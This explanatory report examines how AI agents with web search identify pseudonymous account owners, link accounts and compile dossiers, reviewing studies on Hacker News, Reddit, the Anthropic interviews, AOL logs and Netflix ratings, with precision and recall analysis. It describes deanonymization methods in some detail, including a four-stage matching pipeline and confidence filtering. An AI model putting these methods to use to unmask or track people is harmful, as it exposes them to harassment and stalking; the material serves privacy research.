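# How well AI agents with web search can identify and profile people, and how to test it

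## What does it mean for an AI agent to identify or track a person?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that plans and carries out many steps by itself. An agent with a web search tool can try to work out who wrote something under a made-up name, or it can start from a real name and gather information about that person from the web. Identifying a person means connecting something without a real name attached (an account, a photograph, an interview transcript) to a particular person. Tracking a person means continuing to find out where they live, what they do and which accounts they use.

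Detectives, reporters, police officers and stalkers did all of this before language models existed. Agents mainly change the cost. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (large language models), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran an agent to identify the people behind online profiles, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. They argue that it used the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise.

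### Four tasks

In an invented example, a woman posts on a forum under a nickname and over two years mentions night shifts on a children's ward, an elderly greyhound and a bus strike that made her late.

Attribute inference means working out facts about her from these posts without learning her name. She is probably a nurse, and the strike narrows down the town. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that does this with four specialised agents. One of them, the Strategist, directs the others as they repeatedly retrieve posts, infer attributes and refine earlier guesses without human intervention.

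Deanonymization goes further than attribute inference by identifying the account's owner by name. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* because deanonymization also requires an agent to narrow the candidates and support a claim about one individual. An agent can also start with a known person and look for an account they keep under another name. Lermen and colleagues associate starting from the account with someone who wants to expose its owner, and starting from the person with a stalker who already knows the victim.

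An agent can also link two accounts of one person without naming anybody. The nurse may use one nickname on the dog forum and another in a support group for people with depression so that readers of one will not find the other. If she has given her real name on either account, linking them identifies her as the owner of both.

The fourth task is compiling a dossier on someone whose name is already known. The agent finds scattered facts about the person's family, relationships, addresses, accounts and history, separates them from facts about other people with the same name, and puts them into one file.

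Each task has users who mean harm and users with good reasons.

| Task | Harmful use | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring attributes | A fraudster picks out lonely or elderly targets; a state looks for members of a religious minority | A social scientist studies who uses a forum |
| Naming the person behind an account | A harasser wants to expose a critic; an employer hunts for the worker who complained | A journalist checks a source; police trace a death threat |
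| Linking two accounts | A stalker looks for the new account of someone who blocked him | A fraud investigator looks for one seller behind many shops |
| Compiling a dossier | An abusive former partner wants an address; a state prepares to pressure a dissident | An employer checks an applicant's history; a lawyer traces an heir |

The same request can fall in either column. An agent asked to find out who runs an account usually has only the requester's word for the purpose.

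The result of one task can also help with another. Knowing a person's town helps an agent find their name, and knowing their name helps it compile a file on them. But success at one task is only weak evidence that the agent will succeed at the next, because an agent that correctly infers that someone is a nurse may still have thousands of nurses to choose from.

### Doxxing and stalking

Doxxing is publishing information that identifies a person or lets strangers reach them, such as a real name, home address or employer, without their consent. The aim is usually to get others to harass them. Identifying the person is preparation for doxxing, which happens only when the information is published. Legal definitions can be much narrower. *Brokered Abuse* (2024), a book chapter on companies that sell personal information, discusses a California rule for stalking victims who register with the state.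 The rule forbids posting their address, phone number or image online only if the poster intends to threaten them or to incite imminent bodily harm. A company that sells the same address without asking why the buyer wants it can fall outside the rule.

Stalking is repeatedly following, watching, contacting or threatening someone who does not want it, in a way that causes fear or serious distress. The exact legal definition differs between legal systems.

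Online search can help a stalker with some parts of this pattern. It can turn up an address or a workplace, or reveal a routine if the person or their friends post about a weekly class or a regular running route. It can also lead to the account that a victim opened after blocking the stalker. But search cannot open private messages, and it cannot show where someone is now unless somebody publishes that. For those things, a stalker has to use a stolen password, spyware or a hidden tracking device, or watch the victim in person. A former partner often knows the address already, so search matters most after the victim has moved, changed jobs or opened new accounts.

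Addresses were already cheap to buy before AI agents existed, at least in the United States. *Brokered Abuse* records cases in which stalkers bought a victim's home or work address from a data broker, at prices from under $2 to a little over $100, and then attacked. Brokers build their files from public records, websites and other companies' data, and the buyer normally starts with a name. Agents are therefore likely to add more by finding what brokers do not sell ready-made, such as the person behind a nickname or a routine pieced together from years of posts.

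### Practical obscurity

Most people have relied on nobody taking the trouble to collect the facts that would identify them, rather than on hiding those facts. This protection is usually called practical obscurity, a term that appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record, arguing that his privacy interest in it was close to zero because each arrest and conviction had already been public. The Court rejected this as a "cramped notion of personal privacy" and saw a "vast difference" between records that a person might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

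On this view, compiling public facts can invade someone's privacy even when no single fact is secret. *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2015) defines obscurity as the transaction costs of finding or understanding information, meaning the effort required. In a 2013 essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Hartzog and Selinger conceded that competent, determined searchers with the right tools will always find the information, though the effort deters less committed ones.

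Cost has protected ordinary people better than celebrities or dissidents, who have enemies willing to pay. Suppose an investigator charges $50 an hour and takes five hours to unmask one account. Someone with a grudge might spend $250 to unmask one person, but probably not $250,000 to unmask a thousand. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per run, and at that rate a thousand attempts would cost at most $4,000.

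### Three results from before language models

Computer scientists knew long before AI agents that a few ordinary facts can single a person out. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from 1990 census tables that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) were likely to have a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, date of birth and gender. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. So many people are unique because the possible combinations outnumber the people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, two genders, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays allow 365,000 combinations, but the voter list held only 54,805 voters.

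The 87% is probably too high. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) calculated 63% from the 2000 census. Golle's figure for the census year Sweeney used was 61%, according to *Broken Promises of Privacy* (Ohm, 2010). Identifying someone who is unique also requires a second list that contains the same three facts and the person's name. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and used it to find a public figure in hospital records from which a state agency had removed the names. Six people in the city had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three in his ZIP code.

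In 2006 the internet company AOL released three months of searches by 650,000 users, about 20 million queries, for researchers to study. AOL had replaced each user name with a random number, but Time magazine explains that all of a user's searches were kept under the same number, and a reader could deduce who the person was. Ohm recounts that two New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches about local tradespeople, house sales in one neighbourhood and several people with the same surname. She confirmed that the searches were hers.

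In the same year, Netflix, then a film rental service, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, studied how much an outsider must know about a subscriber's viewing to find their record. Their algorithm scores every record by how closely it fits the known ratings and dates. It gives rare films more weight, using 1/log(*n*), where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The algorithm accepts the best record only if its score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports no match.

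Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out 99% of Netflix records using eight ratings, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. They drew these "known" ratings from the Netflix records themselves, so the percentages measure how distinctive the records are. They also ran a much smaller trial with outside information, using a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database, where people rate films publicly. They found two strong matches but had no independent way to confirm them. They warned that a match can also expose a person later, since anything the person reveals about those films under a new pseudonym can lead back to their real name.

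Narayanan and Shmatikov's ten-year retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019), describes the principle behind de-anonymization attacks: a few data points that don't identify a person individually can do so together. It says that singling out anyone on Earth takes 33 bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, and 33 halvings reduce 8.6 billion people to one. A detail shared by one person in a thousand provides about ten bits, so three such details would leave around eight people in the world if the details were unrelated. Real details are often related (nurses tend to live near hospitals), and then each new one rules out fewer people.

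The three cases required different kinds of data and work. Sweeney needed little programming, but she needed two tables with matching columns. The Netflix attack needed ratings already in numerical form and two specialists to design and tune a scoring rule for them. The AOL reporters used no algorithm. They read one person's searches, which were in ordinary language, and followed up the clues by hand. Ko and colleagues, who reran the Netflix and AOL cases with agents, call these demands a practical privacy barrier. The barrier protected pseudonymous forum accounts because their contents were free text, which the table-matching methods couldn't use and people read too slowly to process in bulk.

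### What an agent adds

An agent works more like the AOL reporters than like the Netflix algorithm. It first reads the free text and forms a rough profile. For the woman on the forum, this is a children's nurse with a greyhound in a town that had a bus strike. It then searches the web, perhaps through staff pages or local news, for a few candidates who might fit. For each one, it looks for facts beyond those in the first profile and checks them against the posts. One candidate left the hospital before the strike, so the agent drops her. Another appears in a photograph from a greyhound charity's open day, so the agent keeps her and looks for something that would rule her out. It repeats these steps until one candidate remains with enough evidence to support the match, or it gives up.

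An AI agent can work from posts without anyone first putting them into columns or writing a new scoring rule for each website. With an ordinary search engine, a person has to choose each query and judge each result, but the agent does both. Lermen and colleagues note that they could not tell how much of their agent's success came from the language model and how much from the search engine, because they could not inspect how the web search systems worked.

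### Precision, recall and abstention

An agent that always produces a name is easy to build but not very useful, so researchers measure both precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable targets that it identifies correctly. An agent abstains when it gives no name because it is not sure enough.

Suppose a test has 100 identifiable targets. The agent names 50 of them, gets 45 right, and abstains on the other 50. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its recall is 45 out of 100, or 45%. The five wrong answers attach accounts to people who do not own them, so a harasser who acted on the agent's answers would abuse five people by mistake.

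Raising one measure tends to lower the other. If the same agent were told to answer only when nearly certain, it might name 20 people and get all of them right, for 100% precision and 20% recall. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) summarises a real case in which Sweeney's method produced a similar pattern. About 579 volunteers in a genetics project had given their ZIP code, birth date and gender. Sweeney named 241 of them, and the project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct, which gives 97% precision and roughly 40% recall.

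Precision also depends on who is in the test. Suppose the example also included 900 accounts whose owners have left nothing on the web to find, and the agent wrongly named someone for 5% of them. That would add 45 wrong identifications. The agent would still find the same 45 people, but its precision would fall from 90% to 47%.

An abstention also differs from a refusal, in which the model declines for policy or ethical reasons, whether or not it could have found the person. Neither gives an answer, and researchers cannot always tell them apart. Lermen and colleagues, for example, report them as a single count in one of their experiments. Low recall can therefore mean that the model was unable to find people or that it refused to try.

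## Can an agent name the person behind a pseudonymous account?

In published open-web tests on forum accounts, agents named between a quarter and two thirds of the owners, but the researchers had to use accounts that were easier to identify than most. In an open-web test, the agent must search the internet for the person and gets no list of candidates.

### Hacker News and Reddit accounts

For the largest of these tests, Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages. These links supplied the correct answers. A language model summarised each user's posts into a profile. To remove direct identifiers, it deleted personal websites, social media handles and the names of code repositories, and replaced the name of any project the user had founded with a general description. It kept universities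 and other institutions, towns, hobbies, technical skills and the names of colleagues.

An agent with web search then tried to identify the person behind each stripped profile. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67% recall), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name 86 times. These counts add up to 337, so one user is unaccounted for. Precision was 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86 to 93%. All the agent experiments together cost less than $2,000. Lermen and colleagues withheld the details of their agent to prevent misuse, so readers can't attribute the 67% recall to a particular model.

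The agent did worse on two smaller sets from Reddit. One set had 25 people who posted in academic forums under usernames that contained their real names. The agent got 13 right (52% recall) and 5 wrong, and abstained on 7, for a precision of 72%. The other set had 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address in a forum for software engineers to get advice on their CVs. The agent got 9 right (25% recall) and 1 wrong, and abstained on 26, for a precision of 90%. Lermen and colleagues think recall was low for the engineers because many of them wrote about software engineering only in general terms, without mentioning a distinguishing employer, project or qualification. With so few people, sampling error alone means the true recall could be anywhere from about 34% to 70% for the academics and from 14% to 41% for the engineers.

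### How weak cues narrow the field

An agent can find a person's name even when no single post reveals much. In an invented example, a man writes on a programming forum under a nickname. In one comment he complains about software for modelling rivers, and a year later he mentions that he works for a regional water authority. He also says that he keeps bees, and that a flood at home once made him miss the second day of a conference where he had just given a talk.

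Suppose his country has 3,000 people who model rivers for a living, and 400 of them work for regional authorities. The conference narrows the search most, because its organisers published a programme naming the speakers. Eleven of the speakers came from regional authorities, and three of those lived in places that flooded that week. One of the three chaired a session on the second day, so the agent rules him out. Another has no visible connection with bees, but this is weak evidence against him, since most hobbies leave no trace online. The third appears in the newsletter of a local beekeepers' association and fits every other cue, so the agent names him.

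Without the conference, the search would have stopped at about 400 people, because no public list would have linked the man's job to names. A weak cue is useful only if somebody has published the same detail next to a name. The second speaker may also keep bees, even if nobody has written about it. If he wrote the posts, an agent that treats the missing evidence as evidence against him will name the wrong man with some confidence.

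### Why real pseudonymous accounts are harder

People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They have had no reason to avoid mentioning their university or colleagues, and any such details stay in their old posts after the link is removed. They also certainly have a public page under their real name for the agent to find. Someone who opened an account to write about an illness or a violent partner may have changed details on purpose, and may have no public page. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, and that their recall is therefore probably higher than it would be for accounts in general.

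In one respect, though, the test may be harder than a real attack, because stripping the profiles removed handles. A real pseudonymous user may have used the same nickname next to their real name on another site, and an attacker could use that clue.

Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real accounts better than recall does, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often on an average profile. Even if they are right, precision would be lower than 90% in a group with many unidentifiable accounts. The agent named the wrong person for about 7% of the Hacker News users. If it did so at the same rate in a group where only one account in ten was as easy to identify as theirs and the rest were impossible to identify, more than half of its answers would be wrong.

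### The Anthropic interviews

Researchers have also tested agents on people who had some reason to expect anonymity. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. The interviewees were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs and 1,000 from the general workforce. Anthropic had removed names and some other details.

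Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the scientists from their interview transcripts. A language model first picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned a publication. An agent then searched for works that fitted each description, gave reasons for and against each one, and rated its confidence. Li repeated the search until no new match received the top rating. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Seven transcripts ended with a top-rated match, and Li judged six of them correct after comparing the transcripts with the publications by hand. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review, and the agent had instead found earlier work by largely the same authors. Finding the publication did not always identify the interviewee, because a paper, unlike a thesis, can have several authors.

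Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it named 11 of them. They judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the named person's academic profile. Ko and colleagues gave the science interviews to a Gemini agent with web access and counted six identifications. In one, the interviewee had described a research philosophy in nearly the same words as a scholar's public profile. Ko and colleagues could not tell whether their six were the same people as Li's, because neither study published names. If every match is right, the three studies together identified between 9 and 21 different scientists.

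All three counts depend on human judgement, because the published interviews come with no list of participants to check against. A researcher can only compare a transcript with a candidate's work and judge whether the methods, dates and team match. This exposes contradictions, but it may not distinguish the interviewee from a colleague on the same project in the same laboratory. Only the participant could confirm the identification, as the woman in the AOL case did.

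Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used repetition to filter out some of the errors. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on all 1,250 interviews, and the first pass gave 124 confident answers. Sixty of those pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself, three to a business, and only 61 to a named individual. Wen and Li then ran the agent up to four times on each promising transcript and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The rate was higher among scientists than in the other two groups. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but an agent can make the same mistake in all four runs if it keeps finding the same misleading web page.

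In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) matched 53 of the same 1,250 interviews to one person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. They then used Presidio, Microsoft's anonymisation software, to mask names and other explicit identifiers in the 53 transcripts, and ran three agents on the results. GPT-5.4-mini still matched 40 of the 53, Gemini 3 Flash matched 27 and GPT-5.1 matched 26. The interviewees were recognisable mainly from their descriptions of their work, which Presidio leaves in place.

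Being identified could hurt the participants. Li notes that some scientists had criticised their colleagues, admitted doubts about their own skills or described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might forbid. A day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic and proposed that it take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to publishing their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for the general workforce included a statement that participants' answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic reworded the dataset's description to make the consent clearer and, as of 8 January 2026, had done nothing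 further.

### Search histories and chat logs

Ko and colleagues also used the 2006 AOL search logs, in which reporters had once identified a woman by hand. They kept long search histories that contained clues to a location and used a language model to discard any in which people had searched for their own name. They then selected 40 of the remaining histories that had repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. They gave only the searches to a Gemini agent with web access.

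In 10 of the 40 cases, the agent proposed a name that Ko and colleagues could corroborate from public evidence. In some, searches related to a business matched a public register. In others, an institution identified someone only when combined with local details, or an unusual project title matched a published record. These people had typed the searches about twenty years earlier. Attaching a name to such a history links that person to every search in it about an illness, a debt or a family crisis.

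Conversations with a chatbot may reveal more than searches do, because the chatbot asks follow-up questions and people answer them. Ko and colleagues used GPT-5 to pick out 30 of 1,916 ChatGPT sessions that touched on private matters. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 conversations to the Gemini agent together. The agent combined clues about location, employer, research topic and the timing of events to name one person. The logs came from the researchers' own group of at most 12 possible users, and the person was one of them. This is better confirmation than in the AOL cases, but it is incomplete because Ko and colleagues had no record of which user had held which conversation. They could confirm that the person belonged to the group, but not that every clue came from that person.

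None of these counts gives a rate for the public. The 25% figure (10 of 40) comes from the AOL histories that looked most promising, and nobody knows how many of the remaining users an agent could identify. Li's 24 scientists were only those who had mentioned a publication, less than a fifth of the scientists interviewed. Ko and colleagues say their case studies show that such identification happens but cannot establish how often. The 3.4% that Wen and Li found is less selective because it comes from a complete set of interviews, but it still describes professionals who agreed to talk at length about their jobs, depends on one small model, and includes only matches that held up in the repeat runs.

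### Tests with newer models

Wen and Li built a second test in which they knew who each person was, using 822 people who had held question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. GPT-5.4-mini used facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person in the style of the Anthropic interviews, and Wen and Li removed direct identifiers. Readers asked to tell the invented interviews from real ones did no better than chance (49% correct).

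Wen and Li tested 15 model configurations in October 2026, some of which used the same model with a different amount of reasoning or without search. Five configurations named the right person in 47 to 48% of the interviews: GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. These results cannot be compared directly with the 67% from Hacker News, because a model could give several names for each interview and was counted as correct if any of them was right.

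For the six strongest configurations, only 18 to 45% of the names they gave were correct. But each model rated its confidence in each name, and when Wen and Li kept only the names rated high or very high, 89 to 97% were correct. Kimi K3 still gave a name with one of those ratings in about 39% of the interviews. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong answers without checking them, at least with a model whose ratings are reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings were less reliable. Its "very high" answers were correct 97% of the time, but its "high" answers were correct only 44% of the time.

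With web search off, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15 to 28% of the people from memory, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. With search on, in 22% of all the interviews, Kimi K3 guessed the right name first and then searched for it to confirm it. In another 19%, it found the name in its search results before searching for it. Memory should help much less with people who have little written about them online, so a test on people with public pages will tend to overstate how well an agent can identify obscure people.

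The agents had more trouble finding the right page than recognising the person on it. When the right name appeared anywhere in the search results, they identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best configuration brought up the name in only 53% of the interviews. When the name appeared but the agent chose someone else, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

Success also depended heavily on the person's occupation. Averaged over all the configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. Wen and Li attribute the gap to public indexes of professors' institutions, research areas and publications, which together identify one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. The test itself may also explain part of the gap, because an interview about AI at work gives an actor fewer chances to mention identifying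 facts. The actors' interviews did contain a smaller share of the facts collected about them.

Wen and Li describe the change from GPT-4.1 Mini (released April 2025) to GPT-5.6 Terra (released July 2026) as a qualitative shift. On a sample of 143 interviews, each solved by at least one configuration, GPT-4.1 Mini with search named 42% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting named 95%. Some of this difference comes from comparing a small model that does little reasoning with a stronger one that does a lot. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Terra named 86%, still about twice as many as GPT-4.1 Mini.

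### Where identification has failed

Some attempts have found nothing. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* describes an informal trial with one profile on Steam, a video game platform. GPT-5 Pro and Claude declined the request, and DeepSeek and Manus searched but found nothing useful. One profile is too few to draw a conclusion about gaming accounts, though many accounts do contain little about their owner's life.

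The largest negative result concerns court rulings. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested language models on 7,673 anonymised rulings by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, all from 2019. The court checked the promising guesses, since only it knew who the people were. The models identified only one person, and the two that succeeded were small models trained on legal texts. GPT-4, tested on the 50 rulings where other models' guesses looked most plausible, kept answering that the person was not named in the text. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cited this finding as the current state of the risk for well-anonymised Swiss cases.

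The models in that experiment could not search the web, however, so they had to rely on their training data to identify people. They did much better with people who were likely to appear in it. When Nyffenegger and colleagues masked the names in Wikipedia biographies, GPT-4 gave at least part of the right name within five guesses for 71% of the biographies.

A smaller experiment with seven rulings came closer to what an agent does. Nyffenegger and colleagues had already identified the seven people by matching the rulings with newspaper reports, which took a lot of manual work. Without the reports, no model identified any of them. The researchers then collected about 100 relevant articles per case, mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones, and added a search tool that passed the closest passages to the model. With this setup, GPT-4 identified five of the seven, though it gave the full name in only one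 case, and GPT-3.5 identified four.

The main obstacle in 2023 was therefore collecting the right articles, which people did by hand and agents now attempt by themselves. Nyffenegger and colleagues measured a low risk for models working from memory, which does not show how a search agent from 2026 would do on the same rulings. That is difficult to test properly. FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg (2025), whose linguists are developing automatic anonymisation for German verdicts, describes controlled experiments on how well people succeed when they search the web or use language models as "almost impossible". Nyffenegger and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models gained search tools, and they urged courts to test their anonymisation regularly before publishing.

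## Does identification still work across thousands or millions of accounts?

Language models can pick out about half of their targets from a pool of 89,000 accounts when the accounts contain plenty of detail about their owners' lives, but less than a tenth when they contain little. The published figures for a million accounts are extrapolated from smaller pools.

This evidence comes from fixed-pool tests, in which a program must pick the right match from a given set of candidates instead of searching the web. These tests cannot show whether an agent would find the right web page, but they let researchers choose the number of candidates and know whether the right one is among them. Researchers can also measure recall at any level of precision they choose, whereas an open-web run like the one on Hacker News gives only one precision figure and one recall figure.

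### The four stages

For these tests, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline with four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate. It always runs them in that order instead of planning its own steps, so it isn't an agent.

In the extract stage, a language model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short summary of what the posts reveal about the author. It does this for the target and for every candidate.

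The search stage takes the target's summary and returns a shortlist of the most similar candidates. A model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer can compare two embeddings almost instantly, which matters because 987 targets and 89,000 candidates make about 88 million pairs, far too many for a language model to read.

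In the reason stage, a language model compares the shortlisted summaries with the target's and chooses the candidate most likely to be the same person. In two of the three experiments below, a stronger and more expensive model then checks the match.

The calibrate stage gives each proposed match a confidence score, so an attacker can discard every match below a chosen cut-off.

The pipeline needs the reason stage because similarity is good for narrowing a pool of candidates but bad for picking one person from it. In an experiment with Reddit histories, the most similar candidate was the correct match for only about 60% of targets, but the correct match was among the 15 most similar for about 80%. An embedding blends all the details in a summary, so two pediatric nurses who live in the same town and own dogs will have similar embeddings even if one is 25 and the other is about to retire. A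 reader would see that their ages rule out a match.

Similarity is also a poor guide to whether the pool contains a match, since someone whose interests are common can closely resemble a stranger. Lermen and colleagues took 10,000 targets, half of whom had a match in the pool, and ranked them by how closely each target's best candidate resembled them. The ranking was barely better than random at separating targets who had a match from those who didn't.

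### From LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts

The largest pool contained about 89,000 active Hacker News users. Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each owner's Hacker News account. As in their open-web test, they knew the correct matches from links in the Hacker News biographies, and they removed direct identifiers beforehand. Grok 4.1 Fast chose one candidate from a shortlist of 100, and GPT-5.2 checked the choice and rated its confidence.

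For comparison, they adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method to describe each person by 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers, schools and programming languages. At 99% precision, this classical method had a recall of 0.1%, or one person out of 987. Search alone reached 4.4%, and search with reasoning reached 45.1%, or about 445 people correctly matched with about four wrong answers.

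The classical method was a weak baseline because its fixed list of 332 attributes leaves out most of what people write about themselves. Comparing 4.4% with 45.1% is more informative because both figures come from the same summaries and shortlists.

The 45.1% recall is less certain than it looks. When Lermen and colleagues repeated the match to study the effect of pool size, recall at 99% precision with all 89,000 candidates was 33.0%, and they don't explain the difference. At 99% precision, a few errors determine where the cut-off falls. The whole test can include only three wrong answers at 33.0% recall and four at 45.1%, so one or two high-confidence mistakes can change recall substantially. At 90% precision the two runs nearly agree, with recalls of 54.2% and 55.2%.

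### Reddit users split in two

Few people link their accounts publicly, so to get larger tests, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. But these halves are probably more alike than two accounts that someone keeps separate.

One experiment covered 9,781 people who had posted in 2024 both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller film forums. It split each person's posts into two halves, one from the main forum and one from the smaller forums. The extract stage kept only film titles, dates, ratings and remarks about the films, leaving out jobs, towns and families. The model usually had to guess the ratings from the tone of the comment.

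From this limited information, GPT-5.2 matched 8.5% of the users at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. Recall rose sharply with the number of films a person had discussed in both places. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for people with one shared film, 8.4% for two to four, 23.2% for five to nine, and 48.1% for ten or more. Nearly half of the users had only one shared film, and only 241 had ten or more. Lermen and colleagues excluded people with no shared films, whom this method could not have matched.

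The third experiment used much longer histories, from 5,000 Reddit users who had each posted at least 200 comments over at least three years. Lermen and colleagues cut each history in two and deleted a year's worth of comments around the cut, so that the halves would not discuss the same news or house move. The program had to match each earlier half to the right later half in a pool of 10,000, of which 5,000 came from other users and were added to make the task harder.

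Gemini 3 Pro picked one candidate from each shortlist of 15. The calibrate stage then ranked all the proposed matches through a 15-round tournament, in which GPT-5-mini compared the matches two at a time and judged which was more plausible. The tournament raised recall at 90% precision from 47.8% to 67.3%. It only works for someone attacking many accounts at once, because a single match can't be ranked against others. Whether it helps also depends on the models. In the film experiment, where the stronger GPT-5.2 had already rated the matches, a tournament run by GPT-5-mini cut recall by more than half.

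| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News: recall at 90% precision | at 99% | Split Reddit histories: recall at 90% precision | at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With tournament | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 68% recall at 90% precision" without naming the experiment. The closest result from a full candidate pool is the 67.3% for split Reddit histories. Recall was also close, at 68.3%, for LinkedIn and Hacker News, but only with the pool cut to 1,000 candidates. Neither figure is the chance of identifying an ordinary pseudonymous account.

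Some of the success may come from memorized training data, since Lermen and colleagues suspect that most language models were trained on Hacker News and Reddit, though probably not LinkedIn. But they point out that GPT-5.2 matched more people when it reasoned for longer, which memorization alone would not explain. A later model might reason better, but it could not recover a match that the search stage left off the shortlist. For the split histories, this limits recall to about 80% unless the shortlist gets longer.

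### The Netflix attack repeated with agents

Ko and colleagues tested agents on the Netflix ratings, the kind of data the classical method was made for. They drew 1,000 users at random and took two to eight ratings from each as the attacker's knowledge. They then shifted about half of those ratings by one star and every date by up to 21 days. The agents had to find the user's full record among the 1,000. They could write and run code but had no web access, and their instructions told them only in general terms to compare films, ratings and dates.

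With eight known ratings, every method found at least 97% of the records. With two, GPT-5 found 79.2%, the classical method 56.0%, and Claude 4.5 53.3%. The 56.0% understates what the classical method can do, because that run treated dates more than 14 days apart as a mismatch, and about a third of the shifted dates were off by more than that. With a 21-day tolerance, it found 60.2%. Claude 4.5's result varied by about 19 points either way over three random draws, so it may be no worse than the classical method.

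Ko and colleagues found that when Claude 4.5 failed, it had often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to choose between them. Their score counts only correct matches, so it gives no credit for leaving a doubtful case open. Choosing on weak evidence helps when the right record is certain to be in the pool, as it was here, but it produces wrong names when the record may be missing.

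The pool was also small. The same two ratings match far more people in the full Netflix data than in a sample of 1,000. The experiment therefore mainly shows that an agent can do this kind of matching without a specialist to design and tune the scoring.

### When most accounts have no match

In all the results so far, every target had a match in the pool. An attacker can't usually count on that, because a person may have a pseudonymous account but no LinkedIn page, or the reverse. Narayanan and Shmatikov faced the same problem in 2008, since the published Netflix data covered no more than an eighth of the company's subscribers, so they designed their algorithm to be able to report that a target had no match.

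Lermen and colleagues use a formula to show how precision depends on the share of targets who have a match:

Precision(p) = p·TPR / (p·TPR + p·FMR + (1 − p)·FPIR)

- p is the share of targets who have a match in the pool.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of targets with a match whom the program identifies correctly. It is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the program picks the wrong candidate.
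- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom the program picks anyone at all.

The numerator counts correct answers, and the denominator counts all answers. TPR and FMR apply only to targets with a match, and FPIR applies only to targets without one, so researchers can measure the three rates once and calculate precision for any p.

Suppose a hypothetical program has a TPR of 0.40, an FMR of 0.02 and an FPIR of 0.001, which means it wrongly reports a match for one in a thousand targets who have none. The table shows the results of running it on a million targets.

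| p | Targets with a match | Right answers | Wrong answers, match exists | Wrong answers, no match exists | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 990 | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 40 | 2 | about 1,000 | 4% |

The program performs equally well in all three rows, finding 40% of the people who can be found. But when only one target in 10,000 has a match, 999,900 of the million targets have none, and an error rate of one in a thousand produces about 1,000 wrong names and 40 correct ones.

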